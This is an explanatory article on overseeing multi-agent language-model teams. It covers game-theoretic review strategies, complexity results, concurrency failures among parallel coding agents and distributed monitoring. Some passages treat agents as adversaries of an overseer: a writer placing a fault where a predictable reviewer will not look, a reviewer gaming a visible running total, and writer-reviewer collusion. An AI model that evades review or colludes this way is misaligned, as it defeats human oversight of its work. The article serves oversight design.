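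In simultaneous games, a predictable choice is as bad as a visible one. A writer who knows that the reviewer always tests the first of two files will put the fault in the second, without having to watch the reviewer. If the reviewer tosses a coin to choose the file, the writer gets caught half the time, even if it knows the reviewer's whole program, including the odds.

This holds well beyond the coin game. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) restates a classical theorem that when two players with opposed interests may randomise, the value of the game is the same whichever player commits to a strategy first. A player is hurt, however, by letting the opponent see each action before replying. An overseer that picks files for inspection at random could therefore publish its method, as long as it waits until the writer has acted before recording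 each draw in any log the writer can read.

Some games need probabilities far smaller than 1/2. Researchers measure this by a strategy's patience, which is 1 divided by the smallest non-zero probability the strategy uses. A coin toss has patience 2. Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen (2015), in *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives*, use a game called Purgatory to explain how large patience can get. A guard hides a number between 1 and *m*, and an escapee guesses it. The escapee goes free after *N* correct guesses in a row. A guess that is too high loses the game, and one that is too low sends the escapee back to the start. If the attempts go on forever, the guard wins.

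In the smallest case, there are two numbers and the escapee needs one correct guess. An escapee that always guesses 1 never gets out if the guard always hides 2, so it must sometimes guess 2, say with probability *e*. If the guard always hides 2, the escapee then gets out eventually, after 1/*e* attempts on average. If the guard hides 1, the escapee gets out at once with probability 1 − *e* and loses with probability *e*. To guarantee a 99% chance of escape, it must guess 2 no more than one time in a hundred, which means a patience of at least 100. By lowering *e*, the escapee can bring its guaranteed chance of escape as close to 100% as it likes, but never to 100%.

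When the escapee needs a long streak, the probabilities shrink much faster. For large enough *N*, even winning with a fairly small probability requires a patience of at least 2 to the power *m*^(*N*/3), which is doubly exponential in the length of the streak. With two numbers and a streak of 30, the formula gives 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits.

In Purgatory, the guard's strategy makes no difference to the value, so the guard does not need high patience. But Chatterjee and colleagues changed the game so that a coin toss before each attempt decides who plays the escapee, and proved that both players then need doubly exponential patience. They also found games with only one undecided state in which the required patience grows exponentially with the number of actions. These results matter for oversight because an overseer is more often in the guard's position, trying to keep a system out of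 a bad state.

No program could carry out such a strategy faithfully. An action with probability 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴ would almost certainly never occur, even if the program drew a random number every nanosecond for the age of the universe. Researchers built these games as worst cases, and many simultaneous games are milder. Exponential patience is enough if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, and a single simultaneous round needs very little patience for near-optimal play. The extreme cases matter mostly for verification. A written strategy could serve as checkable evidence for a guarantee, but such small probabilities take exponentially many digits to write out.

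### Solving turn-based and simultaneous games

The games that need this much patience are stochastic games, in which each joint action can lead to several next states with known probabilities, as when a test suite misses one fault in twenty. The verifier's task is to find the value of the game, for example the highest probability of keeping bad code out that the reviewer can guarantee whatever the writer does.

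For decades, nobody knew how to solve even the turn-based version in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the game. The problem was solved in autumn 2026, though Asadi and Chatterjee still listed it as a major open problem that November. The first advance was a set of quasipolynomial algorithms, whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes one for turn-based stochastic games, found by an unreleased OpenAI model. In the same month, Soleymani and Farina (2026) presented another, which uses a different method, in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. Their algorithm keeps a range of possible values for every state. In each round it determines which end of each range it can safely trim and removes an eighth of the range from that end, until the ranges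 are narrow enough to give the answer.

Lu and colleagues then found an algorithm that runs in polynomial time if the number of states where chance decides the next step is fixed. It removes those states one at a time, roughly squaring the work each time, so it suits games with very few of them. For games with no chance states, it is fully polynomial. By the end of November the general problem was settled too. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the optimal strategy in a stochastic zero-sum game with perfect information, where two players with opposed interests take turns and see everything. Once a verifier has optimal strategies for both players, it can compute the game's value by solving a set of linear equations.

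Simultaneous stochastic games remain harder, though Asadi and Chatterjee have narrowed the difference. They consider three versions of the problem. The approximation problem is to compute the value to within a chosen error. The gap problem is to decide whether the value is clearly above or clearly below a threshold, and either answer is acceptable if the value is close to the threshold. The exact decision problem is to decide whether the value is at least the threshold, however close the two are.

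The approximation problem is now known to be in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Previously, checking a solution required the power to solve NP problems, because the strategies were too large to write out and the compact notation for them was hard to check. The gap problem is in both NP and coNP, so a "yes" and a "no" each have a short proof that a computer can check quickly. An earlier argument for this contained an error. Neither result provides a fast way to find the solution or the proof.

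The exact decision problem is at least as hard as PosSLP, which is the problem of deciding whether a short list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from the number 1, gives a positive result. Carrying out the operations directly takes too long because repeated squaring soon produces numbers with exponentially many digits. Asadi and Chatterjee also proved an upper limit on the difficulty. A verifier can translate both "yes" and "no" answers into the question of whether some polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers.

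| | Turn-based stochastic game | Simultaneous stochastic game |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies needed | One action per state | Probabilities, sometimes doubly exponentially small |
| Approximating the value | Polynomial time | In TFNP |
| Clearly above or below a threshold? | Polynomial time | In NP and coNP |
| At least a given threshold? | Polynomial time | PosSLP-hard |

For oversight, the gap problem is probably the one that matters. The probabilities in any model of a language-model team are rough estimates, so it would make little sense to ask whether the risk of a bad release is exactly 1% or slightly higher. On the gap problem, the known advantage of taking turns is smaller than the table may suggest. The only lower bound Asadi and Chatterjee give for it is that simultaneous games are at least as hard as turn-based ones. That was some evidence of difficulty while nobody could solve turn-based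 games quickly, but a polynomial-time algorithm now exists for them, so the bound is no longer evidence that simultaneous games are hard. A fast method for those may yet be found.

Soleymani and Farina's algorithm also approximates the values of simultaneous games in quasipolynomial time, provided that rewards are discounted by a fixed factor at each step. The running time depends on how close that factor is to 1. To approximate an undiscounted game, a verifier may need a factor doubly exponentially close to 1, which makes the bound on the running time exponential. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the long horizon, as well as from the simultaneous moves.

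All these results assume that both players see the current state. Agents that work from long and partly outdated transcripts don't see it, and the question of what a team of such agents can bring about is undecidable in general.

### Counting joint actions

These running times are measured against the size of the game, and a simultaneous game can be very large. Gutierrez and colleagues give the size of a game without chance as |St| × |Ac|^|Ag|, the number of states times the number of actions raised to the power of the number of agents. Five agents with ten actions each have 10⁵ = 100,000 joint actions in every state. This growth is separate from the state explosion caused by interleaving, and it occurs even in a game with a single round.

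It might seem that taking turns gets rid of it, because each agent then chooses among only ten actions. But the model now needs intermediate states to record what the earlier agents chose. The first agent's choice adds 10 edges to the graph. The second agent can be in any of 10 states, with 10 edges each, and so on:

10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,110

A turn-by-turn tree that records every choice is thus about 11% larger than the table of joint actions it replaces. Rajasekaran and Vardi describe a saving from 2^*k* entries to 2 for each pair of states, but it applies to games that are turn-based from the start. If a verifier spreads a simultaneous round of ten agents with two actions each over ten turns, the 1,024 joint actions become 2,046 edges.

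Turns save space only where the verifier can merge intermediate states. Suppose the five agents are reviewers who each give a score from 1 to 10, and only the total decides whether the code goes out. The model can drop who gave which score and keep only the running total. The number of possible totals is 1 before the first reviewer, 10 before the second, 19 before the third, 28 before the fourth and 37 before the fifth. The model therefore has 95 states with 10 edges each, or 950 edges instead of 100,000.

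The merging works because of the rule for the total, and taking turns is only one way to use that rule. The simultaneous game also has a short description, "add up the five scores". Bouyer and colleagues discuss such compact encodings and raise two difficulties. First, a shorter input makes the problem harder relative to its length, so the running time need not fall. Second, no encoding is short for every game. With |St| states there are |St|^(|St| × |Ac|^|Ag|) possible transition tables, so any encoding needs at least |St| × |Ac|^|Ag| × log |St| bits for some of them.

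Merging histories into one state must also account for what the agents know. If the reviewers really score in turn and read each other's comments, two histories with the same total may lead the next reviewer to give different scores, so they need separate states. The same is true of a group chat that copies every message to everyone, so the full tree is the right model there.

If the reviewers really score simultaneously, the merged model has the reverse problem, because it lets the fifth reviewer see the running total. If that reviewer wants the code released, it could then give exactly the score the code needs to pass, which is impossible when the scores are sealed. The verifier can prevent this by marking the intermediate states as indistinguishable, as Laroussinie and colleagues do. The guarantee is then correct for the simultaneous system, but the model is now a game with hidden information,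 so the fast algorithms for turn-based games no longer apply.

### Checking equilibria

Modeling a teammate as an adversary that will do anything to cause a failure is pessimistic, because agents usually have tasks of their own. A verifier may instead want to know what happens if each agent pursues its own task competently. Gutierrez and colleagues describe rational verification, which checks a requirement only against the runs that could result from rational choices. Choices usually count as rational if they form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.

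Bouyer and colleagues give the example of two devices that share a wireless channel. Each has enough energy for one transmission, and if both transmit in the same time slot, both fail. The game's equilibria include the outcomes in which the devices transmit in different slots and both succeed. If the devices had to take turns, they couldn't collide, so the verifier would have no collisions to check for.

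In other games, simultaneous moves can leave no equilibrium without random choices. Matching pennies has none, since one of the two players always wants to switch. Bouyer and colleagues note that such an equilibrium always exists if the players take turns and each wants some event to keep recurring forever. Deciding whether there is one in which particular players succeed takes polynomial time in these turn-based games, and they extended that result to simultaneous ones. They measure the time against the size of the full transition table, which still grows with the number of joint actions.

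Their method turns the simultaneous many-player game into a turn-based two-player game. The first player proposes a joint action at each step, and the second has one agent depart from the proposals to try to prove that they don't form an equilibrium. Strategies depend only on the states seen so far, so the first player may not know which agent departed and has to answer for every agent that could have. The agents still act simultaneously, and the turns are only part of the verifier's calculation.

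Rajasekaran and Vardi studied a task that sounds easier, checking strategies that are already given. Each agent's strategy is a finite program that may make random choices, each agent wants to reach one of its goal states, and the game ends after a set number of steps. Checking whether the strategies form a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the input. This is partly because a step limit only a few digits long can specify a very long game.

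The hardness proof uses games in which only one agent acts in each state. The worst-case complexity class is therefore the same whether agents take turns or any fixed number of them act at once. This is the clearest exception to the idea that systems are easier to verify when their agents take turns.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a stricter standard than Nash equilibrium, but it is easier to check. It requires each agent's strategy to remain its best choice after every possible history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. Rajasekaran and Vardi proved that a verifier can check this in PSPACE, meaning with polynomial memory, whether the agents take turns or act simultaneously. The verifier only has to test whether any agent could gain by departing from its strategy for a single step and then returning to it, and it can run these tests in parallel. To check a Nash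 equilibrium, it has to find the most an agent could gain from a whole series of departures, where each step depends on the later ones. For a verifier with limited resources, the choice of standard may matter more than whether the agents take turns.

Neither standard covers collusion, because both consider only one agent changing its strategy at a time. A writer and a reviewer might gain a good deal by changing their strategies together, even if neither would gain by changing alone. Gutierrez and colleagues extend rational verification to a standard called the core, which rules out any set of strategies from which some group of agents could profitably break away. In their basic version, a group can break away only if all its members would benefit whatever the remaining agents do. This condition depends on what a coalition can force, and they show how to write it in ATL\*. The complexity of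 the problems they consider ranges from PSPACE to triply exponential time.

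## When parallel agents share files and memory

Agents can ruin each other's work even when they have the same goal and none of them makes a mistake. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give an example with two coding agents that share a project folder. Agent A is adding a feature to the file main.py, while agent B tidies up the file utils.py. With times filled in and a search added, the run might go like this:

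1. At 0:00, A reads utils.py and finds a function called f_A that does what it needs.
2. At 0:10, A starts writing code for main.py that calls f_A. This takes three minutes.
3. At 1:00, B searches the project for other code that calls f_A and finds none.
4. At 1:30, B changes the function's name to func_A and saves utils.py.
5. At 3:10, A saves main.py. The program now fails, because main.py asks for a function that no longer exists.

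Either order would have worked if the agents had taken turns. If B had gone first, A would have read the new name. If A had gone first, B's search would have found the call in main.py, and B would have updated it.

### Stale reads and lost updates

A's problem is a stale read, which means A acts on information that another agent has changed since A read it. In a lost update, two agents read the same version of a file, each edits its own copy, and the later save overwrites the earlier one. If A speeds up one function in utils.py while B fixes a bug in another, the agent that saves last erases the other's work without any error appearing. When Khan let four agents write to one shared item without protection, he saw silent overwrites in all 20 trials. In his work on verified detection, he also reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance.

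Giving each agent its own files prevents lost updates but not stale reads, so the program can still break when agents A and B write to different files.

Ordinary software also has these two problems, but language models make them much more likely. A database operation may take a millisecond, whereas an agent may think for minutes between reading a file and acting on it. Suppose other agents save changes to a file at random, once every ten minutes on average. If an agent acts *T* minutes after reading the file, the chance that its information is out of date is 1 − e^(−*T*/10). That is about 1 in 600,000 for a delay of one millisecond and 26% for three minutes. If the agent relies on ten such files, the chance that at least one has changed in three minutes is 95%. Lyu and colleagues observe that agents do read this widely, often searching whole projects before they start. Many of the changes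 won't affect the agent's plan, so the chance of harm is lower.

### How often concurrency is the cause

Yang and colleagues argue that when agents share changeable state, many failures usually blamed on poor communication are really concurrency problems. They support this claim with a table of earlier studies, but the original studies give it mixed support.

The best evidence comes from *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026), which tested a team made up of a manager agent and several engineer agents. The manager divides a programming job among the engineers, who each work in their own copy of the project, and then merges their finished work into the main copy. On PaperBench, where agents write code to reproduce a research paper, a team with two engineers scored 63.3%. When the engineers shared one workspace and were told not to interfere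 with each other's work, the team scored 55.5%, compared with 57.2% for a single agent.

On Commit0-Lite, where agents write software libraries that must pass a set of tests, the isolated team again did best, with 59.1%. This time the shared-workspace team, at 56.1%, also beat the single agent, at 53.1%. Geng and Neubig attribute this to the libraries' clear file structure, which makes the work easier to divide. The isolated team beat the shared-workspace team by 3.0 points here and by 7.8 on the other benchmark. Neither comparison includes a team whose engineers take turns, so the results don't show how either kind of parallel work compares with turn-taking.

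In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent part of a data set and asked the team for an answer that depended on all of it, such as the largest number. Yang and colleagues attribute 67.1% of the failures to concurrency. That figure is the sum of two of Liu and colleagues' categories, agents that submitted an answer too early (37.2%) and teams whose members submitted different answers (29.9%). But these are percentages of all classified runs, including successful ones, and 67 runs fall into both categories. Counting each run once gives 135 of about 301 classified runs, or 45%.

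Concurrency also seems unlikely to have caused these failures. The agents already worked in synchronised rounds, so messages sent in one round arrived at the start of the next, and the data stayed the same throughout. In a team of a hundred, one agent stopped asking too soon and submitted its answer after contacting only 28 agents, though nothing it had read was out of date. Liu and colleagues blame the agents' reasoning, because the agents often collected enough information but failed to combine it correctly.

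Yang and colleagues also cite MAST, a catalogue of failures that human experts compiled from recorded runs of multi-agent systems. They report that 36.9% of its failures come under "inter-agent misalignment", which, in their own interpretation, results from stale reads and inconsistent state. But misalignment can also mean that an agent ignored a message it had received, which no form of concurrency control would prevent.

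In *S-Bus*, Khan cites the catalogue as evidence that consistency errors cause 23–31% of failures in LangGraph, a popular agent toolkit. In his work on verified detection, however, he writes that concurrency failures are largely absent from such catalogues, because current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared state.

It is therefore still unclear how common these failures are in ordinary use. Khan looked for stale reads in 300 sessions with GPT-4o and found them in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three workloads. He had designed two of the workloads to produce the lowest and highest rates.

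### Serializability

Database designers dealt with these problems decades ago and settled on serializability as the standard. A concurrent run is serializable if the participants could have produced the same outcome by working one after another in some order. Lyu and colleagues apply this to agents through two conditions. Every read must return what the agent would have seen at its place in that order, and the final state must be the one that order would have produced.

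One can check whether a run has an equivalent sequence by working out which agent must come before which. In the rename example, A read utils.py before B changed it, so A must come before B. But B searched main.py before A changed it, so B must also come before A. These constraints form a loop, so no order satisfies both. When the constraints in a run don't form a loop, any order that satisfies them is an equivalent sequence.

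With serializability, an overseer can skip most of the 34,650 orderings counted earlier for three agents with four actions each. If every run is serializable, with each agent's whole task as one unit, the final state always matches the result of running the tasks one at a time in one of 3! = 6 orders. If the system also fixes the order in advance, the overseer has only one to check, and the agents can still work in parallel.

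How much the guarantee rules out depends on the size of the unit. If each action counts as a unit, all 34,650 orderings are already one-at-a-time sequences, so the guarantee rules out none of them. The guarantee also covers only what the agents read and how the run ends. A run can expose private data for a minute and still end in a good state.

### Locks, validation and ordered merges

Two-phase locking prevents conflicts by making agents wait. An agent takes a shared lock on whatever it reads and an exclusive lock on whatever it writes, and holds all its locks until it finishes. Several agents can read an item together, but an agent must wait to change it until no other agent holds a lock on it.

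In the rename example, A holds a shared lock on utils.py, and B holds one on main.py because of its search. B can't save utils.py until A finishes, and A can't save main.py until B finishes. This is a deadlock, and to break it the system has to cancel one agent's work and restart that agent.

Optimistic validation lets agents work without locks. Each agent keeps its changes private while the system records which version of each item it has read. When the agent finishes, the system checks whether any of those items has changed since. If none has, the changes go live; otherwise the agent starts again. B would finish first and save the new name. A would fail the check, start again and find func_A, so the outcome would be the same as if A had started after B finished.

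Agents waste more work the more often they collide. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, an agent needs 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average. That is 1.35 attempts at the 26% chance of a stale read calculated above, and 20 at the 95% chance for an agent that relies on ten files.

When agents write code in parallel, each usually works in its own copy of the project. The copies are then merged into the main version one at a time, so the merge order sets the sequence of changes. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed the merging of 747 pairs of changes that AI agents had proposed concurrently. Overlapping edits caused the merge to fail in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent and 41.7% of pairs from different agents.

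These are only the conflicts that merging software detects. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists four kinds of conflict: textual, syntactic, build and semantic. In the rename example, A and B edit different files, so a line-by-line merge succeeds, but the program still fails. To catch such faults, someone has to test the combined program after each merge, using tests that cover the part that broke.

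Lyu and colleagues add that some shared state can't be copied. An agent that repairs a running computer cluster has to change the real cluster to see whether the repair works.

### Agents that repair their own plans

Both classical methods suit agents poorly, according to Lyu and colleagues, because a lock may last for minutes and a restart may throw away minutes of work. Their system, CoAgent, relies instead on the agents' ability to understand a change and adapt to it:

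1. Before the agents start, the system ranks them. This ranking is the sequence that the outcome has to match.
2. Every tool declares what it reads and writes. When an agent reads an item, the system shows it the changes from agents ranked before it and hides those from agents ranked after it.
3. Changes take effect immediately. If a change affects something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the system notifies that agent. The agent then decides whether its plan depends on the old value and redoes only the affected steps.
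4. If changes to the same item arrive in the wrong order, the system can undo the later-ranked one and apply it again after the other. Nearly every tool that changes something comes with a way to undo it.

Notices go only from earlier-ranked to later-ranked agents. If they went both ways, two agents could keep overturning each other's work. For example, if one agent must set *x* to half of *y* and the other must set *y* to half of *x*, each change would prompt another, and the agents would never finish.

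Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks, half of them office work and half cluster repairs. They wrote the second task in each pair to conflict with the first. They ran each method ten times per pair, with agents using DeepSeek v4 flash, a low-cost model. The table shows average speeds for all ten pairs and timings for the cluster case described earlier, in which one agent copied a faulty service just before another repaired it.

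| Method | Average speed (one at a time = 1) | Cluster case | Correct in cluster case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1.00 | 50.2 s | Yes |
| No coordination | about 1.5 | 31.8 s | No |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Optimistic validation | 0.93 | 63.7 s | Yes |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 s | Yes |

Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. Locking caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Optimistic validation caused 0.95 restarts per trial and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as running the agents in turn, while CoAgent used 1.15 times as many as running them in turn. In the cluster case, CoAgent's second agent corrected its copy within 6.4 seconds of the repair by changing one setting, whereas optimistic validation discarded about 32 seconds of work.

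CoAgent gives an overseer a fixed turn order to reason about while the agents work in parallel. Lyu and colleagues proved that the outcome matches what the agents would produce by taking turns in this order, but the proof assumes that agents respond correctly to every notice. In five of the hundred trials, an agent received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered. The proof also applies only after all the agents have finished and dealt with their notices. Until then, the shared state may include changes that CoAgent will later undo, so an overseer who looks at it may see a state that no turn order would produce.

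### Rejecting work that relies on old information

Khan's S-Bus server leaves less to the agents' judgement, because it rejects an agent's save if the data the agent read has since changed. In Khan's example, four agents are fixing a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. One agent changes the shared description of the database from PostgreSQL to SQLite while two others are writing code and tests for PostgreSQL. The server rejects those two agents' saves, so they read the new description and try again instead of saving work for the wrong database.

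Khan compared S-Bus with two established databases, PostgreSQL and Redis, under heavy competition for the same items. Together, the three systems rejected 427,308 conflicting saves and allowed no silent overwrites. In a separate test where agents planned data pipelines, 590 of 639 saves relied on outdated information when the check was off, compared with none of 638 when it was on.

Preventing stale reads did not always improve the work. In 600 runs where each agent wrote to its own item, a language model judge rated every result coherent, whether the agents had read current or outdated information.

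A program that looks for conflicts may itself contain errors, a problem that Khan's work on verified detection addresses. He mathematically defined four anomalies: stale reads, agents acting on a plan their supervisor later withdraws, agents choosing a tool that is no longer available, and tool actions taking effect in the wrong order. He then wrote a detector for each and gave a computer-checked proof that it raises an alarm exactly when a recorded run meets the definition. He also built a system that cancels work based on a withdrawn plan. In live tests with models from three families, it prevented the withdrawn-plan anomaly in all 120 sessions in which a supervisor withdrew a plan.

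Protection added less overhead in Khan's tests than in Lyu and colleagues'. In 1,800 sessions with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, optimistic validation increased token use by about 8% on one workload and made no clear difference on the others. Locking multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude. The size of the unit of work may explain the difference between the two studies. Khan's unit is a single cycle of reading, generating and writing, whereas a restart in Lyu and colleagues' tests discards an agent's entire task.

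### Where these methods fall short

Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or making a payment. Khan describes an agent that drafts a flight booking for 14 June while the user moves the trip to 21 June. A check just before the booking would catch the mistake, but a check afterwards would be too late. CoAgent blocks tools that take irreversible actions until every earlier-ranked agent has finished, so agents take turns on these actions.

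The methods also need a complete record of what each agent has read, which S-Bus often lacks. CoAgent avoids such gaps by not giving its working agents an open command line, which would let them read and change things without a record. Instead, another agent builds tools for them, and each tool declares what it reads and writes.

On 71 cluster tasks with a stronger DeepSeek model, this second agent built 25 tools, and the agents that used them solved 63 tasks, while an agent with an open command line solved 45. The restriction evidently did no harm, but CoAgent had an advantage in this comparison because its tools carried over knowledge from earlier tasks.

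Changes can also come from outside the team. *A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents* (Li, Bu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 158 bugs in 34 agents that work with images, screens or physical surroundings. In some, the surroundings changed between the agent's last look and its action, and in others the agent looked again before its action had taken full effect. Both can happen to an agent that works alone, so taking turns doesn't prevent them.

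Text raises a different problem, because conflicts are hard to define. In a database, two operations conflict if they involve the same item and at least one of them changes it. For agents, this rule flags harmless changes and misses real conflicts. If one agent adds a line to a log that all the others have read, the rule flags a conflict because their information is out of date, though the line probably matters to none of them. But the rule misses the contradictory designs that, as noted earlier, S-Bus lets agents save. Tracking single functions or paragraphs instead of whole files reduces the false alarms but doesn't reveal the contradictions.

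Khan found that protection against overwriting can even make a shared text worse. When several agents wrote to the same text and S-Bus preserved every contribution, a language-model judge found contradictions in all the results. When later saves could overwrite earlier ones, the judge found contradictions in 85.6% of the results, because overwriting had removed some of the contradictory passages. Khan concludes that agents need to work in sequence for this kind of writing.

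A serializable run can also end badly if the equivalent sequence would have ended badly. Suppose B renames the function without first searching for code that calls it. Nothing then requires B to come before A, so the run is equivalent to A followed by B, and the program would be just as broken if they had taken turns. Yang and colleagues don't mention a search, so their original example, taken literally, is of this kind. Optimistic validation would still prevent the breakage, because B finishes first and A has to start again, but locking would not, because B would wait for A to finish and then rename the function anyway.

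Lyu and colleagues assume that each agent can do its job regardless of the order in which the agents act, and they treat exceptions as faults in task assignment. An overseer has to check that assumption separately.

### What taking turns costs in time

Agents that run one at a time don't need most of this machinery, but they can take much longer. If a fraction *s* of a job has to happen in sequence and *n* agents can divide the rest equally, a parallel team needs *s* + (1 − *s*)/*n* of the time the same agents would need taking turns. Seven agents can therefore finish in a seventh of the time at best.

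Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) came close to that limit in *MegaAgent*. Their seven GPT-4o agents wrote a playable board game in 800 seconds when groups of agents worked in parallel, and in 4,505 seconds, or 5.6 times as long, when the groups worked one after another. By the formula, only about 4% of the work had to happen in sequence. Yang and colleagues list this among their evidence that concurrency mechanisms affect results, but both versions produced a working game, so the effect was on speed. The system also protected the parallel agents' work by checking for conflicting edits and handling file versions one operation at a time.

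The difference was larger on a job that involved drafting national policies. The parallel system finished in 2,991 seconds with 590 agents. Wang and colleagues stopped the one-at-a-time version after 14,400 seconds, before it had finished.

Other teams gain less from working in parallel. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, two uncoordinated agents were about 1.5 times as fast as two agents taking turns, not twice as fast, because a pair finishes only when its slower agent does. Simultaneous rounds also lose time because each round lasts until its slowest agent finishes.

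A parallel team can be slower than a single agent. On PaperBench, Geng and Neubig's isolated team took 2,080 seconds, compared with 1,804 for one agent, and cost about twice as much. On Commit0-Lite, it took 1,583 seconds, compared with 693, and cost about four times as much. The engineers worked in parallel, but the manager still merged their work one piece at a time. The team did score higher than the single agent on both benchmarks.

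Closer review also adds time. In a smaller test on eight libraries, Geng and Neubig had the manager review each engineer's code before merging it. The pass rate rose from 55.1% to 60.2%, and the running time from 2,244 to 3,689 seconds.

Taking turns therefore slows agents down the most when their tasks are independent, which is also when they are least likely to interfere with each other. When tasks collide often, it may slow them down very little. On Lyu and colleagues' colliding tasks, running the agents one at a time was almost as fast as locking and faster than optimistic validation. Only CoAgent was both much faster than running them one at a time and usually correct.

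## Watching and stopping agents while they run

Running agents one at a time may be slow, but it makes a run easy to follow. The log is a single sequence, and the system is in one definite state before and after each action. An overseer can check these states one by one to see whether two dangerous things were ever true at the same time. A run of twelve actions has thirteen states to check, whether the builder fixed the order in advance or a manager chose it during the run.

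This holds only if everything an agent starts during its turn stops when the turn ends. A coding agent may start a long test or a web server that keeps running after its turn, so the next agent is not acting alone.

When agents act in simultaneous rounds, the system has a definite state between rounds. Asynchronous agents never reach such a point unless somebody stops them. They may run on different machines, and their reports may reach the monitor (the program or model that follows the run) out of order. Marzullo and Neiger's *Detection of Global State Predicates* starts from the fact that a monitor inside such a system can't observe the run as a single sequence. The monitor can still work out which events could have influenced which others.

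### The happened-before relation

Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, gave the standard definition in 1978. It has three rules:

1. If one agent carries out *a* and later *b*, then *a* happened before *b*.
2. If *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, then *a* happened before *b*.
3. If *a* happened before *b*, and *b* happened before *c*, then *a* happened before *c*.

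Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. If event *a* happened before event *b*, then *a* could have influenced *b*, but it didn't necessarily do so. When agents share files, one agent saving a file and another reading it can count as sending and receiving a message.

Vector clocks make the relation easy to check. Each agent keeps one counter for every agent in the team. It adds 1 to its own counter at each event and attaches all its counters to every message it sends. The receiver raises any of its counters that are lower than those in the message, and adds 1 to its own counter for the receive event. In the log below, the planner, writer and reviewer each have three events.

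| Event | Vector (planner, writer, reviewer) |
|---|---|
| P1: planner sends the writer a new rule | (1, 0, 0) |
| P2: planner receives the writer's message | (2, 3, 0) |
| P3: planner tells the reviewer that the update is done | (3, 3, 0) |
| W1: writer receives the rule | (1, 1, 0) |
| W2: writer opens the live customer records for editing | (1, 2, 0) |
| W3: writer closes the records and tells the planner | (1, 3, 0) |
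| R1: reviewer pauses backups to run a test | (0, 0, 1) |
| R2: reviewer resumes backups | (0, 0, 2) |
| R3: reviewer receives the planner's message | (3, 3, 3) |

W2 is the writer's second event, and R3's vector has 3 for the writer. Since 3 is at least 2, W2 happened before R3. R1's vector has 0 for the writer and W2's vector has 0 for the reviewer, so W2 and R1 are concurrent.

Lamport's own clocks are simpler and give each event a single number. An agent raises its number at every event, and the receiver of a message moves its number past the sender's. Sorting the events by number, and breaking ties by any fixed ranking of the agents, produces one sequence. In this log, R2 gets the number 2 and W2 gets 3, but their order is arbitrary, since other clocks that obey the same rules would reverse it. An overseer reading the sorted log would still conclude that backups were running again before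 the writer opened the records.

Lamport also warns about influence that the system doesn't record. In his example, a person makes a request on one computer and then phones a friend, who makes a request on another. The system may order the friend's request first because the call took place outside it. The unlogged reads that Khan found with S-Bus leave a similar gap. If one agent learns of another's change through an unlogged read, the two agents' actions may look concurrent even though one caused the other.

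### Whether a bad condition held

To find out whether the customer records were ever open while backups were off, the overseer needs a global state, which gives every agent's position at once, such as "planner after P1, writer after W2, reviewer after R1". A global state is consistent if every message that has been received has also been sent. In terms of vectors, no agent's vector may count more of another agent's events than that agent has carried out. A state with the reviewer after R3 and the writer after W1 is inconsistent, because R3's vector counts three writer events.

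The nine events allow 64 combinations of positions, of which 22 are consistent. The records are open and backups are off in only one of those 22, the state after P1, W2 and R1. The log doesn't show whether the system was ever in that state.

Cooper and Marzullo (1991), in *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates*, therefore separated two claims. A condition *possibly* held if at least one ordering that fits the log passes through a state where the condition is true, and *definitely* held if every such ordering does. In the example, 16 of the 28 orderings that fit the log pass through the bad state. The records were therefore possibly open without backups, but not definitely, because the reviewer may have resumed backups before the writer opened anything. The fraction 16/28 is not the probability that the bad state occurred, because the orderings are not necessarily equally likely.

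To check both claims, a monitor can build the consistent states level by level, where the level is the total number of events so far. After four events, the example has three consistent states:

- The writer has closed the records and the reviewer hasn't started.
- The records are open and backups are off.
- The reviewer has resumed backups and the writer hasn't opened the records.

The condition "possibly" held if the monitor finds at least one bad state. To check whether it "definitely" held, the monitor discards bad states as it goes and keeps only the states a run could reach without passing through one. If no states remain at some level, the condition definitely held, but in this example two remain.

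The answer would change if the agents had exchanged two more messages. In one, the writer tells the reviewer that the records are open, and the reviewer reads this before resuming backups. In the other, the reviewer tells the writer that backups are off, and the writer reads this before closing the records. The period with open records and the period without backups would then each have begun before the other ended, so they would overlap in every ordering that fits the log.

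An alarm based on "possibly" can be false. Kshemkalyani and Singhal (2008), in *Global Predicate Detection*, note that a monitor may report a condition that never held, and that a monitor that checks only occasionally may miss one that did. Cooper and Marzullo still consider "possibly" useful for debugging, because it almost certainly points to a bug even if the condition didn't occur in that run. An overseer who stops a team on such alarms will sometimes stop it unnecessarily. Under turn-taking, only one ordering fits the log, so "possibly" and "definitely" are equivalent.

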